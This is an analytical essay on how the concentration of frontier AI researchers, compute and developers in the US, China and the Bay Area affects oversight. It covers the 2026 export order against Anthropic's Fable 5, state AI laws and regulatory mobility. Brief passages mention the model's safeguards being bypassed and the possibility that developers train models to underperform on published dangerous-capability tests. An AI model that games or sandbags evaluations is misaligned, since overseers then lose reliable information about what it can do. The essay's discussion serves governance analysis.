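# Whether geographic concentration of frontier AI expertise eases or hinders governance

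## What is concentrated, and where

Frontier AI developers are the companies and institutes that train models at or near the highest level of capability available at a given time. Training such a model takes people who have done it before, a very large number of specialised chips and a great deal of money, and few organisations have all three. Most of those that do are headquartered in the United States or China, and several of the American ones (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) are a short drive from one another in the San Francisco Bay Area.

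Geographic concentration of frontier AI expertise could make AI easier or harder to govern. If everyone who can build a dangerous technology works in one or two countries, then one or two governments can inspect and regulate them without waiting for the rest of the world. But a government that hosts a valuable industry may not want to burden it, people elsewhere have no vote on the matter, and rivals who recruit from the same small pool may push each other to go faster. Both arguments are plausible, and the choice between them depends partly on what kind of governing one has in mind and partly on what exactly is concentrated in one place.

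Governance covers at least three jobs. Oversight is a public authority's ability to see what developers do and to make them change it. Control of compute means deciding who gets the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Coordination means getting companies or states to keep to a common limit that each would be tempted to break alone. Geography affects each job differently. Oversight requires legal authority over a developer's people, offices and records. Control of compute requires power over data centres or chip factories, which a government could in principle have without any frontier researchers in the country. Coordination depends on how many parties have to agree and whether they answer to the same courts.

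Researchers, company headquarters, compute and chip manufacture can each be concentrated in one city, or in one or two countries, and the four need not be in the same place. A developer can have its headquarters in California, train its model in Tennessee and buy chips made in Taiwan. A cluster is a city-scale concentration of many firms and specialists in one industry. It affects which employers people move between and which local laws apply. National laws, export rules and treaties work at the scale of countries.

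### Researchers

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, is the fullest recent count of AI researchers. It was published by the China centre of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It covers NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's most selective conferences, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced about 40% of those authors. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Ma's *Washington Post* article, gives the exact number as 10,280.

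The career histories came from OpenReview, where authors submit papers to the conference and enter their own education and jobs (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools processed the records and people checked the output. The country of a researcher's first degree stood in for country of origin.

Between 2022 and 2025, the share of the researchers working in China rose from 27% to 41%, while the share working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%.

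With more than 10,000 people in the sample, chance error is only about one percentage point. A bigger worry is that authors in one country may fill in their career profiles more diligently than authors in another, which would shift the shares however large the sample. Other counts of the same conference do differ by more than a point. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), another Carnegie publication, puts the 2022 shares at 42% for the United States and 28% for China. For 2025, the Carnegie study found that 57% of authors had taken their first degree in China, while an analysis by *The Economist*, which 凤凰网 also covers, found 51%. Differences of four to six points are too small to explain a rise from 27% to 41%, but they are nearly as large as China's seven-point lead, so the evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the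 lead.

Of researchers with a first degree from China, 69% now work there, up from 57% in 2022. The equivalent figures are 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe. Ma and Yang attribute the increase in China to plentiful jobs in the Chinese AI industry and tighter American visa rules. That seems plausible, but their data don't cover why researchers work where they do.

The study also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures almost certainly compare the number of researchers who work in each country now with the number who took their first degree there, rather than measuring one year's migration. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives workplace shares of 34.2% for the United States and 40.6% for China, which make it possible to check this. About 3,500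 people in the sample work in the United States and about 1,300 took their first degree there, a difference of roughly 2,200. About 4,200 work in China and about 5,900 took their first degree there, a net loss of roughly 1,700.

The United States can have a large stock of immigrant researchers and still, in a given year, lose more people to Europe than it gains from there. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the European policy institute Interface, tracked more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals between April 2024 and September 2025 and found more of them moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years. But if the United States keeps 89% of the 13% of authors who began there, about two thirds of the authors who work there came from elsewhere.

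### The staff of frontier developers

All of this is about people who write conference papers, and they are a poor stand-in for the people who build frontier models.

Many of the researchers in the Carnegie sample are academics. The workplaces with the most researchers in the sample are Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST, whereas in 2022 Google had the most. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin authors who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States in 2025. Of those, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. About half were therefore in universities, even though the United States has the most frontier developers, and those at companies included people at firms such as Apple and Tesla. A professor may have excellent ideas about machine learning but no access to a frontier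 model's training run.

The two groups also seem to have different backgrounds. *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Among all conference authors, 57% began in China, but OpenAI hires mostly in America, so a fairer comparison is with authors at American institutions. In 2019, 27% of them had a Chinese first degree, which is still nearly double the GPT-5 figure. OpenAI may not be typical of other developers, since half the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, according to the same 凤凰网 account.

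Another problem is that a headcount weights everyone equally. Ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred researchers went to work for Chinese institutions. One of them, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, yet Yang counts as only one percent of the sample. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of how the leading developers came to be, describes the people who founded, led and staffed them as a "small and dense" network. It traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had itself drawn heavily on Google's research group Google Brain. If that's right, the population that matters for oversight is much smaller than 25,677, and its geography could be quite different.

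There doesn't seem to be a good public census of frontier AI staff. The evidence is partial and is best for the Bay Area. Interface's global workforce data separates AI researchers and engineers from the much larger body of software and data workers. San Francisco has 3.34 of these researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants, the highest density of any American city, followed by Seattle with 2.81. But Amsterdam has 2.46, and no leading frontier developer has its headquarters there, so the category is too broad to identify frontier staff. Counting all AI professionals is worse, since Bengaluru has over 207,000, more than double the number in any American city.

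Property companies also count AI workers, because they want to know who will rent offices. CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) puts nearly 99,000 AI-skilled workers in the Bay Area and nearly 68,000 in the New York area. The State of AI points out that these counts rest on profiles people write themselves, and that CBRE's total grew 131% in two years while the technology labour market around it grew about 3%. Some of that growth must come from people adding "AI" to their job descriptions. Office demand is harder to inflate this way, and *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports data from the property-software firm VTS showing that a single San Francisco district accounts for a quarter of the office space AI companies are seeking nationwide. VTS sells to landlords and tracks leases that firms are still seeking rather than deals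 already signed, but even if the figure is considerably overstated, the district's true share would still be large.

Company headquarters are similarly concentrated. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* sorts the 500 most valuable AI companies by city. San Francisco has 70, New York 44, Beijing 23, London 19 and Shanghai 10. Adding Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara to San Francisco brings the Bay Area to at least 122, or about a quarter of the list. Most of the 500 don't train frontier models, but the Bay Area's share is far higher among the handful of American companies that do.

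London is the clearest case of concentration outside the United States and China. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* places Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in one district of the city, and adds that London has more AI companies with at least 50 employees than San Francisco does. But these offices aren't necessarily research centres. Hugo, in *OpenAI Has 712 Open Roles*, reports that OpenAI had about 200 people in London when it signed a lease for more than 500 in April 2026, and that nearly all the new jobs there were outside research. An older study by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, shows this pattern at Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* found that 68% of the 62 AI labs it located were outside the United States, while 68% of the companies' AI staff were inside it. Google DeepMind is the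 exception, because it has an American parent company but keeps its headquarters and much of its research in London.

China's frontier developers look more scattered across cities than America's. Moonshot and Z.ai are in Beijing, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team are in Hangzhou, MiniMax is in Shanghai and Tencent is in Shenzhen. The evidence for this comparison is decent for headquarters but weak for staff, because Interface had to leave China's domestic workforce out of its data. The central government's authority reaches all four cities, so the scatter matters less for national oversight than for anything that depends on engineers being near each other.

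### Compute and chip factories

Chips are easier to count than experts because they leave customs records when they cross borders. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, used those records to estimate where the chips went. In October 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* page estimated that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the processing power because many of its chips are weaker models.

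Earlier estimates relied on publicly described systems, and China describes few of its own. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such estimates and warned readers to treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Customs records avoid some of this problem, but they don't accurately record smuggled goods. Counts of large data centres give a similar picture. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026. One Chinese site that Epoch AI examined, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

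The Bay Area's AI cluster consists of people and head offices. The chips that train the models are mostly elsewhere in the United States, in places as far away as Tennessee, so a California inspector could visit a developer's office and find very few of those chips.

Location also differs from ownership. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any computing they rent abroad. The American 71% measures ownership and the American 72% measures location, so the two figures are close partly by accident. An American company's data centre in Finland counts towards the first but not the second.

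The companies that own AI chips are also often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. If a Chinese developer rents American-owned chips in a Malaysian data centre, Malaysia can inspect the building, the US government can put pressure on the owner, and the Chinese government has authority over the developer. All three governments have some control, which is lost when the chips are counted toward a single country's share.

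Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute of notable models by the developer's nationality and finds almost all of it in models from the United States and China. Yet about 18% of AI compute is located in other countries. Some of that must serve foreign developers, and some is used for purposes other than training frontier models.

Chip manufacture is the most concentrated of the four layers, and neither Washington nor Beijing runs it. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* converts numbers of AI chips into the inputs they require: logic wafers (the silicon that does the calculating), fast memory, and packaging, the step that joins them into one unit. Epoch AI could track the chips through customs records only because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 reports.

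### Putting a number on it

It would be useful to compare people and compute on one scale. Competition authorities have a standard tool for this, which they use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Take each country's share, square it, and add up the squares:

$$C = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If one country has everything, C is 1. If n countries have equal shares, C is 1/n. So for any value of C, 1/C is the number of countries with equal shares that would give that value. Squaring the shares gives the large ones most of the weight, which suits the question because a country with 1% of the world's compute can do little to govern the other 99%.

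For researchers in 2025, the squared shares of the United States and China add up to about 0.28 (0.41² + 0.34²), the same as if 3.5 countries had equal shares. For compute, the sum is about 0.53 (0.72² + 0.10²), equivalent to 1.9 equal countries. Both sums omit all other countries, assuming that the remainder is spread too thinly among them for their squared shares to add much.

| What is counted | US share | China share | C | Equal countries |
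|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, 2019 | 59% | 11% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Conference authors, 2022 | 46% | 27% | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Conference authors, 2025 | 34% | 41% | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| AI compute at end of 2025, by owner | at least 71% | just over 5% | at least 0.51 | at most 2.0 |

The result doesn't depend on the simplifying assumption about the rest of the world. Under the most extreme alternative, with all the remaining researchers in a single third country, the figure for researchers drops from 3.5 equal countries to 2.9. The same change for compute lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.8. Smuggling doesn't change much either. If China really had 15% of compute, and the extra five points came entirely out of the American share, the compute figure would rise from 1.9 to 2.1.

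The index doesn't show which country leads. Between 2022 and 2025 China overtook the United States as a workplace for these researchers, a politically important change, but C stayed the same. The index also can't replace the missing census of frontier staff. They may well be more concentrated than conference authors, given how many of the leading developers are in one metropolitan area, but calculating C for them would require knowing how many people the Chinese developers employ and how many of the American developers' staff work in London.

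Still, the gap between 3.5 and 1.9 is wide enough to remain even if the figures contain considerable error. It is fair to describe compute, but not researchers, as concentrated in one country. Both are concentrated in two countries, since the United States and China together have 75% of the authors and 82% of the compute.

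## What the government of the host country can require

A government's power over a company rests on having the company's staff, offices and bank accounts inside its borders. If an American court orders a developer in San Francisco to hand over its safety tests, executives who refuse can go to jail. A court in Paris can issue the same order but would need American help to enforce it against people in San Francisco.

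Territorial authority lets a host government demand documents from an AI developer, carry out inspections, question staff, block a release and impose penalties. Officials usually start with documents, because they can't ask good questions about a model they don't know exists. A legislature can require regular reports, and an agency with subpoena power can demand particular records, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Inspection lets officials check whether the records are accurate. For AI this mostly means testing the model, including unreleased versions, which officials can do from the developer's office even if the chips are in another part of the country.

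Engineers also know things that nobody wrote down, for instance that a team repeated a safety test until the model passed. A host government can make them testify under oath, or protect them from dismissal if they come forward. It can require a licence before a product is released, or order the company to withdraw it afterwards. Fines and prosecutions give the company a reason to comply. The government can enforce these measures because the company is in the country, but it still needs the legal authority to use them. In the United States, an agency needs a statute that gives it the power in question.

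A simple sum shows why it helps to have few developers in one place. Suppose that it costs *F* for a country to write the laws and assemble a team of qualified evaluators, and *c* to oversee each developer after that. With *n* developers spread over *k* countries, the total cost is

$$kF + nc$$

Regulating six developers costs 6F + 6c if they are in six countries and F + 6c if they are all in one, where F is the cost per country and c is the cost per developer. Sharing a country therefore lowers only the first term, while the second depends on how many developers there are. Sharing a city adds much less, mainly shorter journeys and easier hiring, because national law applies equally in Seattle and San Francisco.

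*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that because few firms build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law" without a large expansion of government. Ball would regulate firms rather than models, since developers now alter their models almost weekly and any technical threshold soon goes out of date. That suits a host government's territorial authority, because firms, unlike models, have a physical location. But Ball thinks a central government regulator would perform badly, and proposes private certification that developers could choose in return for protection from some lawsuits. The advantage of having few firms to regulate may also be brief, because Ball expects any given capability to cost about a tenth as much a year later, when many more developers can afford it.

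### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government began 2026 with few formal powers over frontier models, and its first move was to ask for cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency, the main American signals-intelligence agency, would use a classified test of cybersecurity ability to decide which models were "covered". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose.

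Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Trump had little choice about this, because compulsory preclearance would have needed an existing or new statute, as an article at Just Security, a law and policy forum, points out. However, the disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

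On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

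Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires a particular company to have an export licence, without public consultation. Commerce had already sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the government to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

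Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Danes. A bigger problem is that someone who uses a model over the internet may not have received an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" only if the technology is released to that person. A user gets answers but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software isn't an export.

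The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. But software can also be reconstructed from its compiled form, and the same regulations don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By contrast, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls Commerce's authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. Even on that view, to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to claim that the safeguards don't reliably stop such answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked this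 power.

On 12 June, Anthropic obeyed a government order within hours, even though a court might well have struck it down. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A developer whose executives live in the host country can't safely ignore such an order, even if it can dispute its legality afterwards.

The facts behind the order were also disputed. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method gave access to something like a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later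 tested the method on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order denied attackers little that they couldn't already get from a Chinese model, and Lutnick had no comparable authority over Moonshot.

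It is fairly clear who made the decision, but much less clear how they reached it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on an export licence. Kessler said that the risk assessment had come from elsewhere in Commerce and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing body. Commerce did not publish that assessment with the order. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked for the evidence, the standard that Commerce applied and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether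 Commerce had skipped a consultation that the 2018 act requires.

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to an Axios report on the second letter. Until then the order had shut out some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, so a rule against foreign nationals could seriously disrupt an American developer's own laboratory, even though it exempts permanent residents.

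Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick could still reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and a share of its computing power for tests. By using its power to block, the government therefore obtained much of the information that the executive order only invited developers to share.

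OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request and without a letter, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. The general release followed on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), a day after news that the administration had approved it.

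Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can say how far fear of an export order influenced the company. But when asked what would happen if the next developer didn't volunteer, Kessler answered that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both conclude that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. That seems right for the developers with the most capable models, though a licence normally comes with written criteria and a right of appeal.

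The claim that one host government can act quickly held up in its main test. Two developers changed their release plans within a month, and Washington didn't have to negotiate with any other government. But the process was much cruder than the claim's supporters would want. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials used emergency controls because they had no standard way to evaluate a model and no proportionate remedy, such as an established way to order a repair within two weeks while the model stayed in use.

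### What California and New York require

California also has unusual power over frontier AI developers because so many of them are in one of its metropolitan areas. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

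California law requires developers to report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

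New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and its amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication rules are similar to California's, but it allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has far fewer frontier developers than California, but its law applies to companies whose models operate there, so a state with a large market can, for some purposes, regulate developers based elsewhere.

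Both laws are mostly about documents, and neither requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model or gives state officials a routine right to test one. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The publication rules may matter more than the fines, because a company that has published a safety policy can face legal consequences for breaking it.

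Congress can override (preempt) state laws, and the AI industry has asked it to. Supporters say developers could otherwise face 50 sets of rules for one product. Critics respond that Congress hasn't written any comparable rules, so preemption could leave nothing in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, since a president can't repeal a state statute by executive order.

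OpenAI has proposed a compromise, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would write the contents of SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, into federal law, preempt the states, and strengthen CAISI. The same duties would then apply nationwide, and developers would avoid some duplication. But if federal officials decided not to enforce the law, California could no longer step in.

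### When the host is the problem

The main objection to relying on one host government is that it could be a single point of failure for AI oversight, meaning that the whole system would stop working if that government failed. It may be unwilling to act, may keep what it learns to itself, or may use its power to reward friends and punish enemies. Countries without frontier developers couldn't easily take over, since they have no authority over the staff or the premises.

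There is good evidence that secrecy is a problem. In June the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's model evaluators to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). When the voluntary framework reached its deadline on 1 August, the White House said that it was finished but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The large developers got to read it, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that most open-source developers were left out of the preview. A small company could therefore be subject to rules that only its biggest competitors had read.

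In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued for the documents. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government quickly handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had made in September.

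Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its exact tests for dangerous hacking ability, developers could train their models to do badly on them and attackers could learn what to try. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or who decides. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed benchmarks classified while publishing a rough threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they are subject to review.

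The evidence of arbitrary treatment is more mixed. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military use of its models and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order. EFF, a digital-rights group, sees the order as part of a campaign against one company, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that officials had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and had to delay its general release by 13 days. The controls on Anthropic also ended after 18 days, which would be odd if the aim was simply to ruin it. Officials may have been sincerely worried about the model and quicker to act because they disliked the company.

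A government could abuse this kind of order, whatever motivated this particular one. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an administration that starts by demanding safety measures could later demand changes to what a model is allowed to output. Without published criteria, a developer would struggle to prove that either had happened.

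The US government isn't the only public body with access to American models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, though Anthropic could have refused it access. Other countries would struggle to test such models even if invited. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reviewed public information on 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

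The better substitutes are inside the United States. California can demand incident reports whether or not the White House publishes its framework, Congress can hold hearings, and courts can order disclosure. These checks are weaker than what they would replace. A lawsuit forced the release of the 132 pages, but not of the most important documents, and California's law doesn't give the state the right to test unreleased models. Still, a single host country isn't quite a single point of failure as long as its states and courts can act independently, and federal preemption of state law would remove one of the few backups.

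Giving more authorities the power to block a release makes it less likely that a dangerous model gets through, but more likely that a safe one is blocked. Suppose, for illustration, that each authority has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one. If three authorities judge independently and any one of them can block a release, the chance that all three miss a dangerous model falls to 2.7% (0.3³), but the chance that at least one blocks a safe model rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³). Real authorities would often rely on the same tests and make the same mistakes, so both changes would be smaller. Still, the case for letting many authorities see the evidence is stronger than the case for giving them all a veto. The administration's framework does nearly the opposite by keeping the evidence within a small group.

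### Who is qualified to check

All of these powers depend on officials who can understand what they find. A subpoena for training records is of little use if nobody at the agency can read them, and most people who can read them work for developers or could get a job with one. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026) describe colleagues leaving universities, including Stanford and the University of Texas, for what they call the "Silicon Tower", and fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the developers build.

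The people who leave also gain access that outsiders lack. Frazier and Chandar point out that developers' staff use models months ahead of anything the public can buy, and that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. A professor who stays independent may therefore fall behind without getting any worse at research. Public agencies face the same difficulty and usually pay much less. The June executive order directed officials to hire more cybersecurity specialists, who would help with some of the work, but few of them have trained a frontier model.

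Geographic concentration probably makes it harder for a public body to keep good evaluators, because they can join a developer without moving house. It probably also makes recruitment easier, because a public body that opens an office in the cluster can hire people who would never move to Washington or London. Britain acted on this idea in May 2024, when it announced that its AI institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, would open a San Francisco office. Such an office still has to compete with developers' salaries, so it is likely to do best with people who want public service, have already made their money, or have grown uneasy about their employer.

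Governments could also put their own evaluators inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors who work full time at nuclear power plants. An evaluator based at a developer could see unreleased models and talk to engineers every day, so the government would depend less on what the company chose to report. But inspectors may come to see things as their hosts do, or start hoping for a job there, so the nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector stays at one plant. With several developers a short drive apart, an AI regulator could rotate its evaluators much more often without asking anyone to relocate.

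In June, Anthropic offered to have its own technical staff sit beside government evaluators during tests and to supply some of the computing. Officials would get help from people who know the model well, and the officials could probably start sooner than if they had to build a team from scratch. But the evaluators would depend on the company for explanations and some of their equipment. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate serious incidents, which would let officials check a developer's account when the developer has reasons to leave something out.

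## Whether developers would leave a place that regulates them

A host government has power over a developer only while the developer stays. If a company can respond to a strict law by moving to another state or country, legislators have good reason to keep the law weak. How likely developers are to move depends on why they clustered in the same place.

In 1890, the British economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic explanation of why firms in the same trade cluster, which is that they can share workers, suppliers and ideas if they are near each other. A developer in San Francisco can hire locally when it needs someone who has run a very large training job. Nearby law firms and investors already understand the business. People at different companies also talk to each other, so a good idea at one company tends to reach the others.

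Economists call the extra value that a firm gets from being in a cluster, and would lose by moving away, an agglomeration rent. It helps explain why companies put up with San Francisco's prices, and it gives the local government some room to impose costs. Suppose that a state's rules cost a developer *r* a year more than the rules in the place it would otherwise go. Let *a* be the yearly agglomeration rent, and *m* the cost of the move itself, including staff who quit rather than relocate, spread over the years that follow. The developer stays as long as

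$$r < a + m$$

If being in the cluster is worth $300 million a year to a developer and moving would cost the equivalent of $100 million a year, the developer gains by leaving only if the state's rules cost it over $400 million a year more than a neighbouring state's would.

### How much a host can charge

Economists have studied this question mostly through taxes. Baldwin and Krugman's *Agglomeration, integration and tax harmonization* (2004) showed that a "core" region, where an industry is already concentrated, can charge a higher tax than a "periphery" region without losing the industry. The usual theory, by contrast, is that governments competing for mobile businesses will keep undercutting each other.

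In the model that Baldwin and Krugman built, all the industry starts in the core. The core's government sets its tax rate, the periphery's government responds, and then business owners choose where to work. Let Ω be an owner's pre-tax income in the core divided by what the same owner would earn by moving alone to the periphery, with both adjusted for living costs. If the core's tax rate is *t* and the periphery's is *t′*, owners stay as long as

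$$(1-t)\,\Omega \geq 1-t'$$

If Ω is 1.1 and the periphery charges 20% tax, the core can charge about 27%. But the periphery may be willing to cut its rate to 12% if that would bring it the whole industry. To keep the industry, the core can then charge no more than 20%. Baldwin and Krugman compare the core to a monopolist that sets its price just low enough to keep competitors out. The core's maximum rate depends on how much the periphery would cut its own rate to get the industry, as well as on the periphery's current rate.

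The core can lose its industry all at once. Each firm that leaves makes the core less valuable to the firms that remain, so they have more reason to follow, and the agglomeration rent ends up in the other region. In the example, the old core would then have to cut its rate to 12% to win the industry back from a new core charging 20%. Baldwin and Krugman warn that the loss may be irreversible. A legislature could tighten its rules several times without losing a firm, then lose most of the industry the next time it tightens them.

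European tax data fit the more reassuring part of the theory. Corporate taxes took a larger share of the economy in Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries than in Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece throughout 1965–2000, even as trade barriers fell. Baldwin and Krugman admit that this measure is crude, and richer countries may tax more because they want more public services.

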